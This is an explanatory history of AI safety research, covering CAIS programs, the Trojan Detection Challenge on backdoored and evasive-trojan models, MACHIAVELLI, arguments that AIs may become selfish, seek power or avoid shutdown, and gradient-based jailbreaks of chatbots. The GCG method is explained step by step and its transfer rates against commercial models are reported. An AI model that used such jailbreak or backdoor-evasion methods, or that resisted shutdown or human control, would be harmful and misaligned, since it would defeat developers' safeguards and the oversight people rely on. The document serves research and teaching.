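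Some safety researchers thought that following this rule strictly would be a mistake, because it would rule out realistic approaches, including preference training and robustness, in return for small delays in the spread of AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika had answered a related objection, that some long-term safety problems can only be studied with more capable models. They replied that there were already plenty of neglected problems that did not require such models, and that safety researchers could use whatever capabilities the rest of the field produced. Hendrycks and Woodside conceded that the case for advancing capabilities as a side effect would be stronger if safety work ever became impossible without it. The disagreement is largely about whether enough of the important problems pass the test.

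### A center with computers, courses and prizes

Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded CAIS in 2022. In a hiring notice, the center said it wanted most machine-learning researchers to know the arguments about risks from AI, and a significant share of them to work on the problems directly.

The most expensive thing the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) offered academics was computing power. Universities can rarely afford to run large models, so CAIS gave researchers free use of 256 A100 GPUs, the processors companies were then using to train language models. Its *Compute Cluster* page refers applicants to "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" and to the CAIS online course for suitable topics, so the 2021 list became a guide to which projects could get computing time. By CAIS's count, the cluster supports about 20 research laboratories. CAIS now accepts new outside applications only from researchers who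 hold AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* page also lists the course, discussion groups and mentors for people taking it, $2,000 scholarships for students who find a research mentor, a newsletter, and a workshop at the 2022 NeurIPS conference. Prizes went to work that the field had neglected. At the ECCV vision conference in 2022, CAIS sponsored three best-paper awards for robustness to attacks beyond small norm-bounded changes, including visible attacks and unforeseen types of attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors had asked for this research in 2021. Another competition, SafeBench, offered $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks, with five of $20,000 and three of $50,000.

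### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behavior that someone has planted in a model. A classifier might read handwritten digits correctly but answer "8" whenever an image contains a small pattern of dots, called the trigger. Testing on ordinary images won't reveal the trojan. The 2021 list gave the search for hidden functions its top score for importance.

Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues ran a competition at NeurIPS 2022, described in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023). Existing detectors often exceeded 90% AUROC on standard trojans, and the organizers wanted to know whether trojans designed to be hard to find would defeat them. They trained 8,000 image classifiers, more than 60 gigabytes in all, on handwritten digits, traffic signs and two sets of everyday pictures. Each entrant's program took an entire neural network as input.

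| Track | Task | Measure | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decide whether a network has a trojan | AUROC | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Target label | Name the label that the trojan forces | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Trigger synthesis | Locate the trigger patch | Overlap | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Evasive trojans | Build trojans that detectors miss | Highest AUROC of the detectors (lower is better) | 73.9% | 49.3% |
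| Final round | Detect trojans made with a top evasive method | AUROC | 60.3% | 100% |

The overlap measure, intersection over union, is the area shared by the predicted and true patches divided by the total area they cover. Two equal squares that overlap by half have a score of 33%. In the evasive track, entrants trained 200 digit classifiers with trojans. Each trojan had to work on more than 97% of images carrying its trigger, so entrants couldn't hide a trojan by making it weak. In the first three tracks, the organizers barred entrants from training extra trojaned networks so that teams with more computing power would have no advantage.

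Entrants found a flaw in the evasive score, which rewarded them for pushing the AUROC of two of the three detectors below 50%, the level of guessing. Reversing the scores of a detector with an AUROC of 20% produces a detector with an AUROC of 80%. Even after correcting for this, the winning trojans were harder to detect than the organizers' own. They also reduced the strongest detector to chance, although the organizers had trained it on the same networks it was tested on.

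In the final round, entrants had to detect trojans built with one of these evasive methods, and two teams scored 100%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a trojan that escapes today's detectors may still be visible to a better one. Here the defenders adapted to a finished attack, much as attackers had adapted to finished image defenses in 2018. The team that won the detection track fitted a simple model to basic statistics about the weights in each layer, which suggests that these trojans left traces in the parameters. However, the detection track supplied about 1,000 labeled networks for training, which someone who downloads a single model from the internet would not have.

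CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) drew 193 teams, 70 of which made submissions. Its page lists a reward of $50,000, and the foundation Open Philanthropy paid for the prizes.

The 2023 edition moved to language models and changed the task from deciding whether a model contained a trojan to finding the triggers in a model that contained many trojans. Entrants knew the harmful text that each trojan produced and had to find the words that set it off. The number of trojans was in the thousands according to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), but in the hundreds according to CodaLab (2023), which hosted the leaderboards. The models came from the Pythia family, according to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024).

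The organizers scored how closely the submitted triggers matched the planted ones (recall) and how often they produced the harmful text. Producing the text was much easier, because many inputs other than the planted triggers could also do it. The best recall was only about 0.16, roughly what an entrant could get by sampling sentences similar to the example triggers. In 2022 detection had proved easy and locating the trigger hard, and locating it remained hard on language models.

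A second track covered red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. Entrants received a model that its developers had fine-tuned to avoid certain behaviors. They had to write inputs that produced those behaviors. During the development phase, automatic classifiers judged whether each input had succeeded, and entrants could submit five times a day, according to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023). The organizers also used human judges for the final ranking. In November 2023, Mazeika told entrants in *TDC 2023 Update* (2023) that manual evaluation was still under way. The center's guide advised against human judges, but classifiers alone were evidently not reliable enough to award prizes. HarmBench, which several of the organizers released in 2024, also addressed how to score such attacks.

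### MACHIAVELLI

In April 2023 Alexander Pan, Hendrycks and others released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that extends the Jiminy Cricket games from blunt acts such as theft and murder to social conduct. It has 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with over half a million scenes, in which the player often decides how to treat other people. According to the Center for AI Safety, its 13 measures of ethical behavior include deception, the pursuit of power and the breaking of ethical rules. A language model, rather than students, labeled the scenes, which made the larger size affordable. Pan and colleagues found its labels better than those of the human annotators they compared it with, although it may miss the same things as the language models that play the games.

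An agent gets a score for reward, which it earns by reaching goals in the game, and separate scores for the harm it does along the way. Pan and colleagues found some tension between earning reward and avoiding harm, since agents trained only to maximize reward tended to behave worse. They then used language models to steer agents toward less harmful choices. Some steered agents improved on one measure without losing on the other, so reducing harm did not always mean giving up reward. However, an agent that improves on both is the ambiguous case in Hendrycks and Mazeika's scheme, like model C.

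### What laboratories adopted, and the objections

MMLU is the clearest success. *Understanding Benchmarks and Motivating Evaluations* lists it among the tests used on current language models, with Anthropic's results for Claude 3.5 as the example. ETHICS, Jiminy Cricket and MACHIAVELLI have had no comparable place in the score tables that companies publish with new models. CAIS's short biography of Hendrycks names three benchmarks: ImageNet-C and two that measure general ability, MMLU and MATH (a set of mathematics problems).

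MMLU's popularity is awkward for a group that warned against advancing capabilities. The benchmark draws on school and professional exams, so it would fail the X-Risk Sheet's question about whether education predicts the skill being tested. If metrics drive the field, a popular test of knowledge leads laboratories to build more knowledgeable models.

In MMLU's defense, it came out two years before the rule, and the rule requires a measure of general ability to tell whether a safety gain exceeds the trend. Laboratories also had strong commercial reasons to improve their models' knowledge, with or without MMLU. This last point is plausible, but if laboratories were already heading that way, MMLU's popularity is poor evidence that the writer of a benchmark sets the agenda. The trojan competition is better evidence, since few researchers had worked on trojans designed to evade detection, and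 within months 70 teams were submitting entries. Even so, it shows only that prize money and a leaderboard can attract effort temporarily, which falls short of changing what a field works on.

Researchers can also raise a score by exploiting a quirk of the test. CAIS acknowledges this in its guide and recommends building tests from many sources of variety. Problems that many people wrote by hand are harder to game than problems that a program generates by changing the numbers. CAIS also expects designers to keep publishing good work on their benchmark, so that others see what honest progress looks like, and to replace the test once models have solved it. Hendrycks and Woodside added that measures do not always stop being useful when people optimize for them, provided something counteracts that pressure, much as laws restrain companies that pursue profit.

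Entrants in the evasive track gamed its score within a single competition, but the organizers noticed and could check the results another way. A fixed benchmark on a public leaderboard has no one in that role. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) criticizes static benchmarks as often invalid and calls for refining metrics repeatedly. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticizes current practice but credits benchmarks with revealing weaknesses in AI systems and advancing the field.

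Even when no one games a safety benchmark, its scores can mislead because models are improving in general. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) later tested statistically how often this happens.

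## The extinction statement and the catalog of catastrophic risks, 2023

Between March and June 2023, Hendrycks and his colleagues published two long papers for general readers and gathered hundreds of signatures for a public warning about human extinction. According to a footnote in each paper, the style is simpler than in the group's usual work, which is for empirical AI researchers. The subject was less new than the style, since the 2021 list of problems had given most weight to long-term and long-tail risks, and the 2022 questionnaire had asked authors how their work affects existential risk.

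OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within days users had persuaded it to explain illegal and dangerous acts, although its developers had tried to make it decline such requests. The group had studied image classifiers that fail under deliberate attack, and ChatGPT gave them an example of a similar failure in a system that could discuss almost any subject.

### The argument from natural selection

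Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition could produce dangerous AI systems even if nobody set out to build one. The argument has two premises:

- Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens safety measures.
- Natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, and the special conditions in which altruism evolves will not hold between AIs and people.

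If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He defined selfish behavior as behavior that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, regardless of the agent's intentions. A lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense because it leaves more descendants.

To show that selection applies to software, Hendrycks used three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Companies already build many different AI systems, base new models on old ones, and copy whatever sells. The conditions do not mention genes, and neither does the Price equation, which gives the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next. In its usual form it is

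$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \text{Cov}(w, z) + \mathbb{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here *z* is an agent's value for the trait, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and the bars mark averages. The covariance is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term covers changes to the trait during copying.

In one example, Hendrycks compared AIs that follow the rule "never break the law" with AIs that follow the looser rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The looser AIs have more options, so he expected them to do better in business. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all agents follow each rule and that each looser agent leaves 1.2 copies for every one a strict agent leaves. The looser share rises from 50% to 54.5% in one generation and to about 86% in ten. AI generations could be very short, so even a small advantage might matter soon. But if developers also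 retrain a tenth of the looser copies to follow the strict rule, the looser share falls to 49.1% in the first generation. The outcome depends on whether selection is stronger than the developers' corrections.

Hendrycks accepted that the question is one of degree. He expected strong selection if AIs adapt quickly, vary widely, and serve companies or countries that compete fiercely. He argued that competition already erodes safety, citing the shift from programs with rules people could inspect, such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks that perform better but that nobody fully understands.

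He also considered why evolution sometimes produces altruism, and doubted that these causes would protect people from AIs. Animals and humans help those who may repay them, but an AI far more capable than any person would gain little from human help. Animals also make sacrifices for relatives, but AIs would be more closely related to one another than to us. A wise AI might discover morality by reasoning, but this would keep people safe only if there are moral truths that reason can find, following them is good for people, and the AI acts on them.

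Hendrycks imagined companies adopting many AI systems, one after another, until people no longer control the result, whereas earlier accounts of AI risk often imagined one superhuman system escaping from the leading laboratory. He proposed several partial remedies, including the artificial conscience that the group had tested in text adventures. He also advised against giving AIs rights for several decades, since rights would make it harder for people to decide which systems spread.

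### One sentence, hundreds of signatures

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. In the introduction, the organizers wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared these concerns. In the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they wrote that they hoped to bring the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions people can express in public without seeming extreme.

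CAIS checked signatures by email or personal contact. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors at Chinese universities and scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology also signed, but no leader from Meta did. Some signers had shaped the field's technical work. Ian Goodfellow had co-written the 2014 paper on gradient attacks, Dario Amodei the 2016 list of accident problems, and John Schulman the 2021 list.

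The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, and recommends no policy. Two months earlier, Elon Musk and many others had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023). Executives competing to build larger models could sign the CAIS sentence without promising to stop. This made a broad coalition possible, but it limits the statement's value as evidence, because a signature shows that someone thinks the risk deserves priority, not how likely they think extinction is or how they expect it to happen.

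The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wrote that his government was looking at the statement very carefully. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament. Newspapers reported the warning widely and focused on the technology executives who had signed it. The Los Angeles Times asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a report by the German broadcaster DW, noted that the statement's introduction was more than twice as long as the statement itself.

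### Four sources of catastrophe

Three weeks later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) described how AI could cause a catastrophe, which the statement had left out, and grouped the risks by cause.

| Source of risk | Kind of cause | Dangers | Main remedies proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Bioterrorism, deliberately released AI agents, propaganda, surveillance | Biosecurity, restricted access to dangerous models, legal liability for developers |
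| AI race | Environmental | Autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare, mass unemployment, dependence on AI | Safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | Leaks, theft, weak safety culture | Audits, several layers of defense, strong information security |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | Proxy gaming, goal drift, power-seeking, deception | Technical research on control |

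The main example of malicious use is an engineered pandemic. Hendrycks and colleagues cited an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens, and they treated the chance of such a pandemic as proportional to that number. An AI that guided untrained people could raise the number by orders of magnitude. Defenders would have little time, since a quarter of the United States caught the omicron variant of COVID-19 within 100 days of its detection. This reasoning depends on lack of expertise being the main obstacle for most would-be attackers. If materials or practical laboratory skill are the larger obstacle, an AI adviser adds less risk.

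A related problem is that the least cautious group can decide for everyone. If 100 research teams each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to release, the chance that at least one would release it would be 63%.

The race category covers competitive pressure that even well-meaning organizations find hard to resist. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise money and keep up with richer rivals. Some employees who cared most about safety left to found Anthropic, which later decided it needed commercial products too. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that sincere concern does not free a company from competition. In his March paper, Hendrycks had described a military version, in which a government that is sure of defeat without autonomous weapons may accept a 10% chance of losing control of them.

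Organizational risks arise even without an enemy or rival. OpenAI researchers training a model to write uplifting text accidentally flipped the sign of the reward during a code cleanup. Overnight, the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped it. Such a mistake could do far more damage in a more powerful system. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommended several layers of defense, which they compared to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. Three independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once only 0.1% of the time. An attacker searching for an input that defeats all three would succeed more often, so Hendrycks and colleagues asked companies to consider the worst case as well as the average one. Image researchers had made the same distinction between attacks and ordinary corruption.

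One way AIs could go rogue is by seeking power as a means to another goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so avoiding shutdown helps it complete even this trivial task. Money and computing power are similarly useful for many goals. As early evidence, Hendrycks and colleagues cited agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek. The hiders received rewards only for staying hidden, but learned to build shelters from nearby objects. This shows that agents can find useful intermediate goals on their own, though building a shelter in a game is very different from resisting human control. The paper describes the mechanisms in the rogue AI category as more speculative than the others.

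### Objections and replies

Critics objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and disinformation. In the Center for AI Safety's press release, Hendrycks replied that society must address present harms and also prepare for later ones, noting that the public had paid little attention to pandemics before COVID-19. The June paper also discusses present harms, such as hospital software that underestimated how much care Black patients needed because it used past spending as a stand-in for health.

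Doing both is possible, but researchers' time and public attention are limited, and Hendrycks's reply leaves open how to divide them. The warning probably displaced little other work within his own group, which had already put long-term risks first in 2021. The warning's effect on newspapers and governments is harder to judge.

The suspicion that the statement was marketing had a plausible basis. A company that calls its product dangerous enough to end humanity also advertises its power, and it may welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford. These motives might explain why some executives signed, but not why retired professors and climate scientists did. The June paper's proposals fit the suspicion only partly. Legal liability would cost the signers' companies money, while limits on releasing model weights would have restricted Meta more, since it released its models' weights and its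 leaders had not signed.

A more basic objection to the biological analogy is that people choose which AI systems to build and buy, much as breeders choose which dogs to mate, and breeders have produced gentle dogs. Hendrycks replied that people make these choices under competitive pressure, so a company that breeds selfishness out of its AI may lose to one that doesn't. He added that it may be too late to select against a trait once society depends on the system. He concluded that nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

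This reply weakens the other half of the argument. If a manager's purchase counts as natural selection, then lions and cuckoos are poor evidence about what selection will produce, because nobody chose them for being useful. Customers often want obedient products. Hendrycks would answer that customers can only select for products that appear obedient. That is a real problem, but it has more to do with the limits of testing than with evolution.

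His definition of selfishness is also very broad. It covers an AI that puts people out of work by automating their tasks, and a chatbot so charming that its users refuse to give it up. This makes it easy to show that successful AIs will be selfish, but much harder to show that their selfishness would lead to catastrophe. Hendrycks noted that languages, musical genres and car designs also meet Lewontin's conditions without threatening anyone. He thought AIs were different because they can act for themselves, may come to exist without people, and may compete with them. The danger therefore depends mainly on those three properties, which were still largely forecasts in 2023.

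Both papers are open to the objection that their claims go beyond the evidence. They rely on historical accidents, analogies and stories clearly labeled as hypothetical. The closest thing to a deliberately released rogue agent was ChaosGPT, which an anonymous project built on GPT-4 and instructed to destroy humanity. It collected information about nuclear weapons and posted tweets. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that current systems could not yet contribute to every risk they described. They argued that regulators usually write aviation rules after crashes, but that society can't wait for an extinction to learn how to prevent one.

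That is a good reason to prepare and run tests, even if the chance of catastrophe is small. But it doesn't support confident predictions, and the March paper makes some. Hendrycks began from the premise that natural selection "may be a dominant force" in AI development and concluded that, by default, altruistic AIs were unlikely to be the fittest and people were unlikely to keep control of which AIs spread.

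### Misuse becomes the research problem

Hendrycks and colleagues listed malicious use first, but they thought an existential catastrophe was more likely to come from countries and companies failing to agree to end their AI races. The group's technical research nevertheless focused mainly on misuse, which was easier to measure with the kind of test the group knew how to build. Researchers can write questions about dangerous knowledge and count how many a model answers, or count how often it complies with harmful requests. No comparable score exists for an arms race between countries, which the group later approached through legislation and a strategy of deterrence.

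The June paper had recommended that developers keep biological data out of training sets, or "excise biological capabilities from finished systems" meant for general use. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Safety Research* page lists the hazardous-knowledge test of March 2024 with the subtitle "Measuring and Reducing Malicious Use With Unlearning", and "malicious use" is also the name of the catalog's first category. Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove a chosen body of knowledge. In October 2024, another benchmark tested whether AI agents would carry out malicious tasks, including fraud and cybercrime.

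These projects had other sources besides the catalog. Hendrycks and his co-authors had already asked in 2021 for ways to make models forget hazardous abilities, and many of the same people wrote both the catalog and the tests. The 2023 papers and the new capabilities of chatbots made that request more specific, with biological weapons as the leading case.

Hendrycks explained the connection to robustness in an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. He called disinformation concerning but said his own focus was on whether AI could help someone make a bioweapon or attack critical infrastructure. If a model has the practical skills of a virologist, he argued, the ability to manipulate viruses could spread from a few hundred specialists to anyone who can download a capable open-weight model or jailbreak a closed one. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a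 request its developers trained it to decline. Adversarial examples had usually caused image classifiers to assign a wrong label, but in the catalog's terms, a successful attack on a chatbot could give a terrorist expert help.

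## Moving gradient-based attacks from images to text, 2017 to 2023

ChatGPT's users found the first jailbreaks by trial and error, and each one took some ingenuity. Attacking image classifiers was easier because a program could use the gradient to search for attacks. A similar program for text would let anyone with enough computing power produce jailbreaks automatically. Researchers had published gradient-based attacks on text classifiers since 2017, but no such attack worked reliably on chatbots with refusal training until July 2023.

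### Pixels and tokens

An image is a grid of numbers, and it is still an image after an attacker raises a pixel's value from 120 to 121, so small steps along the gradient produce valid inputs. Text can't be changed in such small steps because a language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The model's first layer uses a table to convert each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker who has the weights can move an embedding slightly along the gradient, but the new numbers will almost certainly match no token in the table, and a chatbot accepts only text.

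Trying every string is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10<sup>44</sup> different strings of ten tokens.

Text also has no good equivalent of the norm bound that keeps a change to an image invisible. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues noted in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) that inserting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. This mattered as long as the targets were text classifiers, because if an attacker rewrites a favorable film review until people also read it as unfavorable, a classifier that calls it unfavorable is correct.

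### Estimating the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use the gradient without taking small steps. They attacked a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics and reads them letter by letter. Each character enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list with a one in that character's position and zeros everywhere else. The gradient of the loss with respect to this vector has one entry $g_b$ for every character *b* in the alphabet. If an attacker replaces character *a* with *b*, the loss changes by approximately

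$$\Delta L \approx g_b - g_a$$

Running the network once forward to compute the loss and once backward to compute the gradient is enough to estimate the effect of every possible swap at every position, whereas testing each swap directly would take a separate run. But the estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, and replacing one character with another is a large jump, so it can be badly wrong.

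The method worked well on letters. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P made the classifier move an article from "World" to "Science/Technology" with 95% confidence. When the attacker could change up to a tenth of the characters, the classifier gave a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of test articles. People's median accuracy on the altered articles fell by less than two percentage points. Replacing whole words was harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech. With one or two swaps, they fooled a film-review classifier on 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

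Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, gave up on keeping the text natural. They looked for one short string of tokens that would cause a chosen error when placed before any input. If $t$ is an input, $t_{adv}$ the trigger, *f* the model and $\tilde{y}$ the answer the attacker wants, the search tries to solve

$$\min_{t_{adv}}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[L\big(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t)\big)\right]$$

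"Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP" (2019) used a linear estimate of how each token swap would change a model's loss to search for triggers, which are words that cause errors when added to many different inputs. In models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single ordinary word to the start of the second sentence reduced accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs where it did follow. The triggers also reduced the accuracy of a model that wasn't used in the search, from 90.9% to an average of 0.6% on such pairs. The effective words matched known biases in the training data, so these language models had learned shortcuts much like those of an image classifier that recognizes cows by the grass.

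Wallace and colleagues also found a trigger that made GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, produce racist text regardless of what the user wrote next. GPT-2 had no refusal training, so the trigger did not have to overcome any safeguard.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) designed *AutoPrompt* to find out what a pretrained model already knew without fine-tuning, rather than to attack it. Their program added tokens to a question and adjusted them until the model answered well. With these prompts, RoBERTa classified film reviews with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote themselves. Because the linear estimate was unreliable, the program used it only to shortlist tokens for one position in the prompt at a time, then ran the model on each and kept the best.

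Guo and colleagues' Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA) instead gave each token position a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. Probabilities can change by tiny amounts, so the attacker can optimize them with ordinary gradient descent and then sample actual tokens. Two extra loss terms rewarded fluent text and a meaning close to the original. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy at classifying news by topic from 95.1% to 2.5%.

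### June 2023: success through images, failure through text

By 2023 researchers had moved from attacking classifiers to attacking chatbots that decline harmful requests. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the existing attacks could make such a chatbot produce toxic text. They attacked Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA model, using GBDA and ARCA, a more recent relative of AutoPrompt. The attacker controlled up to 30 tokens of the user's message but could not change the marker after the message that signals the start of the model's reply.

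Both attacks usually failed on Vicuna. ARCA succeeded in 6% or 8% of cases, depending on whether the added tokens came before or after the question, and GBDA succeeded in at most 1%. Refusal training might have made the chatbot robust, or the attacks might have been too weak to expose its vulnerabilities. The designers of the image defenses that Carlini helped break in 2018 had faced the same ambiguity and wrongly concluded that their defenses were robust.

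Carlini and colleagues tested two attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on problems known to have a solution, so a perfect attack would solve all of them. They tried up to a million random token sequences in front of a passage and recorded which next words GPT-2 produced. They then chose a very rare word from the results as the target, and the attack had to find any sequence that produced it. ARCA solved 11.1% of cases and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. The attacks' failure against Vicuna was therefore almost no evidence that Vicuna was safe.

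Carlini and colleagues then attacked chatbots that accept pictures as well as text. Pixels vary almost continuously, so the standard image attack, projected gradient descent, worked with little modification. It succeeded in every case on all four versions tested, with only small changes to the random starting images. An attack counted as successful if the reply contained a chosen toxic word or phrase, which was a modest goal, but the attacks showed that some inputs to the language model would override its training. They conjectured that a better search would find text with the same effect.

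### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced a better search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The team came from Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and Bosch, and included Carlini and Milad Nasr from the June paper. GCG leaves the user's harmful request unchanged and searches for a suffix, a string of tokens to add after it.

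An attack needs a loss function to minimize. A harmful request has many possible answers, so making one particular answer likely would be needlessly restrictive. Zou and colleagues instead chose as their target an affirmative opening that repeats the request. Carlini and colleagues had already seen that a model that begins a harmful reply usually continues it. If $x_{1:n}$ is the input, including the suffix, and $x^\star$ is the target opening of *H* tokens, the loss is

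$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p\big(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}\big)$$

The probability of the whole opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. If the opening has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, its probability is 0.1 and the loss is 2.3. A lower loss means the model is more likely to start by agreeing.

Each step changes one token of the suffix:

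1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at every position in the suffix.
2. At each position, use the gradient to shortlist the tokens that should reduce the loss most.
3. Draw a random sample of swaps from all the shortlists and run the model on each to get its exact loss.
4. Keep the swap with the lowest exact loss and start again.

As a made-up example, suppose the vocabulary has only three words, "apple", "river" and "stone", and the suffix is currently "apple apple", with a loss of 2.0. The gradient entries for the three words are 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 at the first position, and 0.2, 0.1 and −0.5 at the second. To estimate how much the loss would change if a new word replaced "apple" at one position, subtract the entry for "apple" at that position from the entry for the new word.

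| Swap | Estimated change | Estimated loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word to "river" | −0.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| First word to "stone" | −0.6 | 1.4 | not computed |
| Second word to "river" | −0.1 | 1.9 | not computed |
| Second word to "stone" | −0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

If the shortlist has one word per position, the program runs the model on "river apple" and "apple stone". "River apple" had the lower estimated loss, but its exact loss is 1.9, hardly better than before. The program keeps "apple stone", with a loss of 1.4, and the probability of the affirmative opening rises from about 14% to 25%. HotFlip would have chosen "river apple" because it relies on the estimate. AutoPrompt would have chosen it too if it had happened to be working on the first position.

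GCG's main change from AutoPrompt is that it compares candidate replacements from every position, whereas AutoPrompt commits to one position before testing any. GCG does this without running the model more often. Zou and colleagues called the change "seemingly minor" but found that it had a large effect. To find a suffix that works on many requests and models, they added up the losses for 25 harmful requests across several open-weight models.

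"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" (2023) explains why its attack hadn't appeared earlier, even though most of the parts had existed for years. Earlier attacks on text mostly targeted classifiers, where adding a string of junk proves little because it may change the correct answer. No added text should make it acceptable for a chatbot to help with a crime, so the attacker doesn't have to keep the change small or natural.

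### AdvBench and the transfer results

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark, AdvBench, to measure the attack. Half of it consists of 500 harmful strings, and an attack succeeds only if the model outputs the exact string. The other half consists of 500 harmful behaviors, written as instructions, and an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply, which sometimes required human judgment. The tests on single models used 100 items from each half. For the last task in the table below, the researchers optimized one suffix on 25 behaviors and tested it on 100 others.

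| Task | Model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact strings | Vicuna-7B | 25% | 88% |
| Exact strings | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3% | 57% |
| Behaviors, one suffix for each | Vicuna-7B | 95% | 99% |
| Behaviors, one suffix for each | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45% | 56% |
| New behaviors, one suffix for all | Vicuna-7B | 98% | 98% |
| New behaviors, one suffix for all | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35% | 84% |

GBDA produced none of the exact strings on either model. AutoPrompt did about as well as GCG at eliciting the behaviors from Vicuna, so the June failure on Vicuna did not mean that the model was hard to attack. GCG outperformed AutoPrompt when the task required exact strings or when the model, like Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, had stronger refusal training.

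These attacks were white-box, so they could not run directly on ChatGPT, whose weights are secret. But the suffixes also worked on models whose weights the attacker never had, as adversarial images often do. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open-weight chatbot, then appended them to 388 harmful requests and sent these to commercial models.

| Model | Request alone | Best single short suffix | At least one of several suffixes |
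|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The paper's running text has slightly different figures, including 87.9% for GPT-3.5, 53.6% for GPT-4 and 55% for the exact strings on Llama 2. The companies have since retired the commercial model versions in the table, so the results reflect refusal training in 2023.

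The last column, which Zou and colleagues called an ensemble, counts a request as a success if any of the suffixes works, so several weak attacks can add up to a high rate. If each of four independent suffixes worked 20% of the time, at least one would work 59% of the time. This is a fair measure of what a persistent attacker could do, but it isn't comparable with the rate for a single attempt. Google's PaLM 2 also had eight chances to respond to each input, which raised its figures further.

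Newer models resisted the attacks better. Refusal training may have been improving, but Zou and colleagues suspected that the attacks worked better on ChatGPT because Vicuna had been trained on its answers. Image researchers already knew that attacks transfer especially well between a model and a copy trained on its outputs. Zou's team proposed testing the explanation by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and attacking those. Claude's chat interface also seemed to screen messages with a separate filter before the model answered. With some manual preparation, the team still got Claude 2 to answer one example harmful request.

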